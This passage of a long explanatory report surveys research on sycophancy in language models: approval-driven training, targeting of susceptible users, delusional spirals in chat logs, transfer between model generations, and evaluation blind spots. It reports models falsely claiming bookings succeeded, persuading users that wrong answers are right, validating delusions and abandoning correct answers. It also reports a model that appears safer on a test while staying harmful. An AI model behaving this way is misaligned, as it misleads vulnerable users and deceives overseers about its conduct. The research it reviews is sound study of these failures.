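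The researchers tried two main remedies. First, they mixed conventional safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful advice, but it cut the score on the same sycophancy test to 0.06. The model therefore appeared safer than it had been at the start. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of making them. When the ticket system failed for a user interested in a film festival, the model warned that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring.

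The simulation made targeting easier than it would usually be in practice. The susceptible users were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward harmful answers, and their character was plainly labelled in the memory. In further tests, where half of the users were susceptible, the model could also learn from subtler cues, such as small differences in the first message, though it sometimes had more trouble telling users apart. Few users wanted harmful encouragement, but those who did rewarded it strongly, and there was no separate reward for accuracy or safety to offset this.

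Later work has tested only parts of this result. Han and colleagues used real people, which Williams and colleagues had considered too costly and ethically difficult, but they broke down their results by topic, not by type of user. El and Zou's method gave models no way to target particular users. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, who used human evaluators and found that models learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. This supports the general concern about training on human approval, but the evaluators were judging answers to set tasks, so the model had little chance to learn about them individually. None of these experiments shows whether a model trained on real users' ratings would learn to single out susceptible users.

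### Comparing the sizes

Percentage increases make these results hard to compare, because a rare habit can double without becoming common. The table therefore also gives the change in percentage points and the factor by which training multiplied the odds of the habit, which the formula for ideal training predicts. The results for the value rubrics use the neutral rubric at the end of training as the baseline. The other results compare a trained model with one that lacked that training.

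| Experiment | Habit | Change in rate | Points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, weight of 0.3 | Saying "bye" | 0.72% to 2.8% | +2.1 | 4.0 |
| El and Zou, Qwen | Disinformation in posts | 1.66% to 4.79% | +3.1 | 3.0 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Errors on plain questions | Varied by task | +7.4 | 1.5 |
| El and Zou, Qwen | Populist campaign messages | 26.69% to 30.01% | +3.3 | 1.2 |
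| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Inappropriate agreement | 37.89% to 39.88% | +2.0 | 1.1 |
| El and Zou, Llama | Disinformation in posts | 7.78% to 5.53% | −2.3 | 0.7 |

These multipliers are small compared with what the theory allows. With a reward gap of 0.10 and a beta of 10 to 100, the range developers commonly use, ideal training would multiply the odds by between 2.7 and 22,000. The largest multiplier in the table is 4, and the multiplier for inappropriate agreement is 1.1. Either the reward gaps in these experiments were smaller than 0.10 or training stopped far short of the ideal. The second explanation is plausible for several of the experiments, because their training was brief and in some cases only taught the model to imitate preferred answers. Commercial training runs can be much longer, so the table is a poor guide to how large the multipliers could get.

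The experiments also differ in how much of the reward came from approval. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' runs, the rubric was the entire reward. El and Zou measured success only by the simulated audience's choice, and most of Williams and colleagues' tests measured it only by users' ratings. Only Han and colleagues gave approval a minor role alongside other rewards. At a weight of 0.1, hearts made up about 9% of the total weight, and the habit of saying "bye" still became nearly three times as common. This result is the closest in these experiments to a small reward for approval growing into a much stronger habit, though the habit was fairly harmless.

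Meta researchers have trained three versions of a model that differ only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions, and another team at the company has since built a test for inappropriate agreement. Meta could now give that test to all three versions to find out whether a small reward from real users also makes a model more willing to endorse their mistakes.

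## How does a slight lean build up across conversations and users?

Once a company releases a model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same until the next update. Agreement with users can still build up, because people send many messages and each answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation.

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of endorsing something false on each turn (an invented rate). If turns are independent, the chance of at least one false endorsement in 50 turns is

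1 − 0.97^50 = 78%

The average number of false endorsements is only 1.5, so most of these long conversations would be sound apart from one or two answers. But turns aren't independent, because the model reads its own earlier answers before writing the next one, and the user may build on whatever it endorsed. In the table, the chance stays at 3% after a sound answer but is higher straight after a false endorsement.

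| Chance of a false endorsement straight after another | At least one in 50 turns | Average number in 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 78% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 78% | 10.0 |

The first lapse is equally likely in every row, so a test of single answers would record 3% for each. The rows differ in how well the model recovers. In the last row, a run of false endorsements lasts ten turns on average.

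Lapses can also cluster in a few conversations. If the model endorsed falsehoods on every turn of 3% of conversations and never in the rest, the average would still be 1.5 lapses per conversation. The average rate per turn is therefore a poor measure of how many people a model misleads, or how badly.

### How a model's answers affect its later ones

Several experiments have tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted errors into a model's record of its own work on a long task. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, although the tasks did not involve pleasing a user. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that models also treat their own earlier answers as evidence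 when answering different questions. Removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity eliminated the effect in all 22 models tested.

It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70 to 90% of errors in multi-turn tasks to the model's previous responses. But *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier responses with short neutral text and found an average effect of only +0.027 across 2,973 paired runs. Both results could be right, because a model whose error first appeared in an early response might make the same error again without that response.

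A lean can build up even when users don't want flattery. *Pigeonholing* (2026) examined cases in which the assistant makes a mistake and the user doesn't correct it, for example because they haven't noticed a bug in the code. Models tended to repeat such mistakes, and did so more as the conversation got longer.

### What changes when the model has information about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested which kinds of personalisation increase inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each aimed at one of 953 fictional people and containing a claim for the model to judge. They then put different material before the same messages and compared the answers of 14 models.

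| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile was only one paragraph, yet it raised inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase.

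The profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) of other text separated it from the question, whether that text was a conversation with the same person or unrelated questions and answers about maths, science and coding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the distance may weaken the profile's influence, and that a long conversation with the same person may make it partly redundant.

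How open the user seemed to disagreement made a larger difference than the profile did. Without any personal material, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. Someone who grows more certain during a conversation, and so less open to correction, might therefore receive more agreement when correction matters most. But the experiment did not follow anyone over time, and the grader considered openness when deciding whether agreement was appropriate, which may have affected the comparison.

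Real users' histories produced larger increases in some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected conversations from 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and asked it 90 questions on average. They gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile distilled from it, then asked each model for advice on ten dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

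| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

These changes are differences in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose by 45 points, from about 30% to about 75%.

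Some of the profile's effect may come from the instruction that accompanied it, which told the model to personalise its answer. The researchers suspect that such instructions influence agreement more than the user's history does, which would explain why a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history in three of the models. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, without removing memory.

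Jain and colleagues also tried filling the context with unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, whereas the technical conversation in the Meta study lowered inappropriate agreement slightly. The two studies used different models, questions and filler text, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Llama 4 Scout's result is also less certain, because the model produced gibberish with more than half of the unrelated contexts and the researchers had to exclude those contexts.

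Political explanations followed a different pattern from flattery, which a model can produce with little information about the user. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. A conversation history moved the explanations towards those views only when the model could infer them accurately from it.

### How often real conversations go wrong

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest for three risks: distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgement, and leading the user to act against their own values. Failing to correct a minor error counted as a mild risk to beliefs, while confirming a delusion or fabricating information counted as a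 severe one.

The severe risk to beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this risk. The researchers assumed the 100 million figure to illustrate scale, and other chatbots may have different rates.

These figures measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. The researchers searched separately for signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting an imagined conspirator, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018%. The 0.048% also includes conversations with only a moderate risk, so it doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of the severe cases led to harm. The true rate of harm could be higher, since many people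 never return to tell a chatbot what happened. It could also be lower for distorted beliefs, because some users may have held the belief already.

Claude put users' beliefs at risk much more often through sycophantic validation than through outright fabrication, which was rare. Typically, a user described a suspicion, Claude confirmed it with phrases such as "100% certain", and the user returned with a more elaborate version. Some users came to see ordinary technical glitches as proof of organised surveillance.

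The researchers sorted 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs into 132 clusters, most of which escalated as the conversation went on. Most conversations that put moral judgements or actions at risk stayed at about the same level. A user who wants a verdict on a partner's behaviour may just ask for another verdict, while a conspiracy theory can keep expanding to include new people and events. A language model judged escalation from summaries of the clusters and did not score each turn, so the study doesn't show how quickly these conversations got worse.

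The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of Claude's conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of use, so an average across all conversations understates the risk for someone seeking personal advice.

A rate per conversation also isn't enough to work out how many users are at risk. Someone who has three conversations a day will have 1,095 in a year. If the severe cases fell at random, 57% of such users would have at least one. If they all fell on the same 1% of users, each would have about 83 and everyone else none. The researchers examined conversations one at a time to protect privacy, so they can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Their other results suggest that the cases are somewhat concentrated, because all three risks were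 more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation.

### How agreement could mislead a careful reasoner

The escalation in these conversations might come from the users alone. To test whether sycophancy could cause it in principle, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user begins undecided between a true view and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each simulated conversation has 100 rounds, and every round has four steps:

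1. The user states one of the two views. The chance of stating a view equals the user's current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it gives whatever report best supports the view the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
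4. The user updates their confidence, assuming that the chatbot picked at random and told the truth.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the view it supports. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99% confident in the false view. That requires odds of 99 to 1, so the user must receive 12 more reports supporting the false view than the true one (1.5^12 is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)^12, or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, about half of the simulated users spiral, because the reports no longer depend on which view is true.

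Between these extremes, what happens depends on the user's confidence in the false view, written here as q. The chance that the next report supports the false view is

(1 − π) × 0.4 + π × q

When π is 0.8, this exceeds 50% once q is above 52.5%. A user who leans only slightly towards the false view will then, more often than not, receive another report supporting it, which makes the user more likely to state that view again. Likewise, a user who leans slightly towards the truth usually gets pushed further towards it. Users end up polarised even though the chatbot does not aim to persuade anyone.

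If π is below about 0.17, the truth has the advantage however deluded the user becomes. But even at a π of 0.1, the simulated users spiralled significantly more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. An unlucky run of misleading evidence leads the user to state the false view more often, and occasional sycophancy then makes it harder for the user to recover. In these simulations, a slight lean in the chatbot grows into firm false beliefs in only a small share of users.

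Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A chatbot that can't invent evidence can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. At least one piece supports the false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. If the chatbot always mentions the more agreeable piece, its reports favour the false view once the user's confidence in that view passes about 71%.

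Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how sycophantic it is. These users spiralled much less often. Their risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because when a chatbot almost always agreed, they soon noticed and discounted what it told them. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot was also truthful, and these users did worse with a truthful chatbot than with one that invented evidence.

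However, the effect on informed users has to be small, because they understand accurately how the chatbot works and their confidence is therefore well calibrated. If they start at 50%, the rules of probability imply that they can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The large effects occur only among users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Those users are not quite "ideal", since they reason perfectly but from a false premise.

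The simulation's users also never ask a friend, check another source or get bored and leave, any of which could interrupt a spiral. On the other hand, real people may weigh evidence less carefully than the simulated users do. The simulation shows that sycophancy can cause spirals, but not how many real ones it has caused.

### Chat logs from people who became delusional

The chatbot in the simulation has no memory of its earlier reports, so all the feedback passes through the user. Real chatbots have that memory, and some of their conversations are far longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically and whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Many of these people believed that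 the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery.

The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are less alarming than they sound because the definition includes restating what the user has just said, which many good listeners do. A more telling result is that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot described a user's idea as the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

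After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages, and after a chatbot implied that it was sentient, they continued for over 50% longer. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably say so and keep talking, whatever the chatbot replies. The study also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without coming to harm.

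The average rate of false endorsements can rise with conversation length even if the rate within each conversation stays constant. Suppose 95% of users have 10-turn conversations, with a false endorsement on 1% of turns. The other 5% are vulnerable people who seek validation, and their conversations last 100 turns, with a false endorsement on 10% of turns throughout. Across all users, the rate is 1.45% during the first 10 turns and 10% after that. On a chart of the average, conversations would appear to deteriorate sharply after turn 10, when in fact only the long conversations remain.

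Following the same conversations over time avoids this mistake. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people collected in the same project. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much earlier messages from each side predicted later ones. A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

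| Influence | Average multiplier on the odds of endorsing a delusion | Time for a message's influence to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 3.0 | 2.5 turns |
| User on themselves | 1.5 | 2.4 turns |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 | 0.8 turns |
| User on chatbot | 1.3 | 0.5 turns |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once, so the average effect is low. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a more lasting effect on what it wrote next. These conversations look like the last row of this section's first table, in which the model is slow to recover from a lapse. If that is right, training a chatbot to resist the user's claims would solve only part of the problem, because the chatbot would also need to take back its own claims.

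But a shared subject could produce a similar pattern. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on an imaginary theory of physics, many of the chatbot's replies may endorse the theory even if none of them influences the next. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could affect their estimates. They say that the order of events is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a cause, and that it would be unethical to test the question by encouraging delusions in real people.

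In one milder experiment, Stanford researchers assigned some participants to discuss their conflicts with a sycophantic model. Those participants came away more convinced that they were in the right, and vulnerability can't explain the difference because the researchers decided who used that model. This is good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen an ordinary person's belief, but it doesn't show that the same process can produce a delusion over hundreds of hours.

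The chatbot's side is easier to test, because a model can answer the same message with different histories. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, sometimes including more of the earlier conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 extra earlier messages. The user's message was the same in both cases, so the increase must come from the longer history.

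The researchers then tried to separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of what the chatbot had already written in it. An extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment or sentience by about 6, but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. Length alone may do little to make a model more sycophantic. The analysis does not show whether sycophancy early in a conversation leads to more of it later, because it was designed to exclude that influence.

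All the newer models were less sycophantic than the chatbots in the original logs, with rates between 9.9% and 37.6% compared with 62.2%. Much of that drop came from how the test was set up. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 35.5% when the researchers ran it again. They had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a new attempt was likely to look better, and the test lacked the original product's memory and system prompts. The difference between GPT-4o's new score and GPT-5.4's score of about 21% is a fairer measure of progress. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of more than 1,000 turns, likewise found that ChatGPT-5 escalated less than GPT-4o but still rarely challenged the user.

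Replaying old logs can't show how users would have responded to the new model, because each user message in the log was written to the old chatbot. If a firmer reply early on would have led someone to drop an idea, the test can't detect that, and it will keep giving the model messages the person might never have written.

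## How can one model's habit pass to the next model?

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote, so the new model can pick up the older one's habits. In the best-documented example, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins far too often. Experiments show that sycophancy can also pass from one model to another, but no public evidence shows it growing stronger over several generations.

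### Goblins in ChatGPT

After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to count those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases alarming at the time, and it has not published the underlying rates.

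The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality that users could select. Its instructions called for enthusiasm about science and playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, with invented rates, the share of answers with creature words might rise from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy instructions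 and from 0.01% to 0.04% without them. Few ordinary users would notice, but the habit would have spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
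5. The model that learns from the examples uses the words even more readily.

In the first three steps, the habit grows within one training run, as the theory predicts. Reusing a model's answers as training data can carry the habit into another model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, although most mentions of frogs were relevant.

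OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

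The evidence for the last two steps is weaker than for the first three. OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, and the faulty reward may also have been part of GPT-5.5's training. We know that the new model's training data included the old answers, but not how much of the habit came from them.

The case also differs from sycophancy because the reward was for playfulness rather than users' approval, and the habit was a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The reward may not have been small, since OpenAI describes the scores for creature metaphors as "particularly high". Sycophancy is also harder to find than goblins, which a developer can detect with a word search, because agreement is the right answer to many questions. The goblin case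 shows one way a habit can pass from one model to the next, but we would need separate evidence that sycophancy spreads the same way.

### What happens when selection repeats

The mathematics of such loops comes mainly from work on image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which later models can learn from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats. In each round, a model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The choice follows a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two options, so people tend to pick outputs they like better, but not always.

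The next model never sees a score or a rejected output. Even so, as K becomes large, each round approaches

new probability = old probability × e^reward / Z

This is the formula for ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty weight (beta) of 1. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of picking and copying have the same effect as one ideal training run with a penalty weight of 1/t. Ten rounds therefore match a penalty weight of 0.1, which is an optimisation strength of 10.

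A slight preference can add up in this way. If agreeing answers beat corrections 52.5% of the time, the reward gap is 0.10, and each round multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.1. For a model that starts out agreeing with mistaken users 20% of the time, the odds after 20 rounds are

0.25 × 1.1^20 = 1.68

which is a rate of 63%.

| Rounds | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 29% |
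| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 40 | 92% |

Agreement grows more slowly when people choose between only two answers, reaching only about 40% after 20 rounds. Twenty rounds would also take years if each round produced a new commercial model, although a developer could repeat the cycle several times while building a single model.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every model learns only from selected outputs, later models end up producing only the highest-scoring outputs the first model could produce. The average of e^reward rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it stops rising only when all remaining outputs score the same.

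Real data changes the outcome. If each round mixes the selected outputs with data from the original source, the average of e^reward still ends up higher than it started, but the model can't drift without limit. The proof of this limit requires that the selected outputs make up less than one in K of the training examples, or under a quarter when people choose from four. The KL divergence from the original data then never exceeds

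−ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

where λ is the number of selected outputs per real example. With four options and one selected output in every ten examples, the maximum is about 0.41.

The limit can hold in practice when selected outputs make up a larger share of the data. In the worked example, suppose the agreement rate in the rest of the data stays at the original 20%, while selection multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.1 each round. The overall rate then settles at a level that depends on the share of selected outputs.

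| Share of selected outputs in the data | Rate at which agreement settles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

Half the data is enough to stop almost all of the habit's growth, but only if that half doesn't reflect the habit's later growth. Web text that contains AI assistants' conversations may reflect it, and would then do less to limit the habit in the next model.

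Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory by retraining an image generator ten times, each time generating 50,000 pictures and keeping 2,500. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator produced almost nothing else by the end. A second test rewarded pictures that a separate program could classify confidently, whatever they showed. The mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven, because the program was more confident about some subjects than others. This resembles the goblin case, in which a reward for one quality also increased another. When selected pictures made up only a third of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

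Real data protects less reliably when someone manipulates the selection. In a related study, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data failed to counter selections designed to mislead the model.

### How people's judgement can shift too

Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's preferences never change. But people also learn from AI systems, and those who pick up a system's bias may pass it on when they supply new training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of this loop in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

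In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these judgements, then had 50 new people do the task. They gave their own answer first, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
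|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before seeing the AI's answers | 49.9% |
| New group, while working with the AI | 56.3% |
| New group, last of six blocks | 61.4% |

The figures for the new group include only the first answer people gave for each face, before they saw the AI's choice. This means people had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

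The AI's bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained the system on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias without increasing it. When they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every group of faces as more sad. With no other useful pattern to learn, the best guess was always the slightly more common label. Approval can influence training in a similar way when the other rewards are tied.

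The bias did not grow when people took the AI's place. People who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another group who saw those people's answers barely changed. Participants learned less of the bias when the researchers told them the AI's answers came from a person, so part of the AI's influence came from its label.

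People learned good judgement from AI as well as bad. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

Researchers also ran a test with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men made up 85% of the financial managers it drew. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. The share did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

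Glickman and Sharot did not complete the loop by training a second AI on data from the people the first had influenced. They also did not test how long the effect lasts. Their AI gave its own judgement of the faces whether or not the participant agreed, so it was not flattering anyone. They therefore did not test whether people who get used to agreement start to reward it more strongly, which would be the equivalent effect for sycophancy.

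*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' mathematics to include people's preferences moving slightly, in each round, towards the average of what the model produces. With no fresh data, the system can settle on any one of many outputs, depending on where it started, but with enough fresh data it reaches the same balance from any starting point.

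According to the paper, even a slight advantage is enough for an output to win in the end, but its main theorem on this point guarantees a win only for an output that already makes up more than three-quarters of what the model produces, and only if people's preferences are already close to that output. The theorem is better evidence that an established habit can become permanent than that a slight one will take over.

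### Whether sycophancy passes on in the same way

The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studied OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The developers labelled nearly half of its preference data without judging individual answers. They had Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B answer each prompt, then labelled the larger model's answer as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected.

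Qwen3-32B gives better answers than Qwen3-0.6B, but it also abandons correct answers more easily when challenged. Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged the correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo 3 learned to abandon correct answers in the same way from DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of answers.

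| Training of OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12% |
| With all the preference data | 32% |
| With only the pairs from the two Qwen models | 35% |
| With the same pairs, but the labels reversed | 0.6% |

DPO makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so the new model learns whatever separates the two older models. Here the differences included quality and a readiness to give in. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of older models. The log ratio of the two sycophancy rates in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the new models' sycophancy rates.

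Individual examples gave almost no sign of this. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely connected to the behaviour did not reduce it. OpenAI could search its data for goblins, but these researchers found no comparable set of examples to remove.

The experiment also suggests that the form of reuse matters. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. The reuse in OpenAI's account of the goblins was also imitation.

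*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports a more extreme result, in which a model became sycophantic after training on number sequences that a sycophantic model had written. This is weak evidence about modern assistants because the study used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scored its answers by their similarity to other text.

Models may also inherit sycophancy before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 3 and two other open models through each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. On tests of behaviors such as validating users and accepting their assumptions, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after fine-tuning.

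Commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the open models' fine-tuning data, and those commercial models had already been through preference training. Approval signals could therefore have shaped the open models through another company's model. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the commercial developers keep their training methods secret.

The two studies disagree about how much preference training adds to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested whether models abandon a correct answer and found that preference training raised OLMo 3's rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used maths and medical questions and a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a single challenge. But both found that the original preference training of another open model, Tülu 3, made it slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer. Preference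 training can therefore pass on more or less sycophancy, depending on the data.

None of these studies tested whether the effect compounds. Blank and colleagues measured one step, from a pair of older models to a new one. To show compounding, researchers would have to use each new model to help train the next over several generations and find that sycophancy kept rising.

Sycophancy has not risen steadily across generations of commercial models. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy to three generations of Google's Gemini models. On a scale from 1 to 5 (most sycophantic), the Flash models scored 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.71 in 2.5 and 1.53 in 3.0. One of the tested Gemini models did the scoring, so small differences mean little. In the tests on conversations with delusional users, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-4o. Either company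 may have worked to reduce sycophancy between releases, so these results can't rule out an inherited tendency to agree, but any such tendency was not strong enough to make every new model more sycophantic.

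## Why can internal tests miss the effect?

Developers test a model in several ways before release, but all of these tests can miss sycophancy. Some measure the same approval that training rewarded. Others measure a different behaviour, or measure sycophancy in too few conversations or in conditions unlike real use. Newer methods can predict some kinds of misbehaviour before release, but nobody has yet published evidence that they can predict sycophancy.

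### Tests that count approval

An A/B test uses real people and real conversations, but it can detect only what it measures. OpenAI's test of the April 2025 update measured ratings, paired choices and usage, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. If training has rewarded approval too much, a test that measures approval will favour the same fault.

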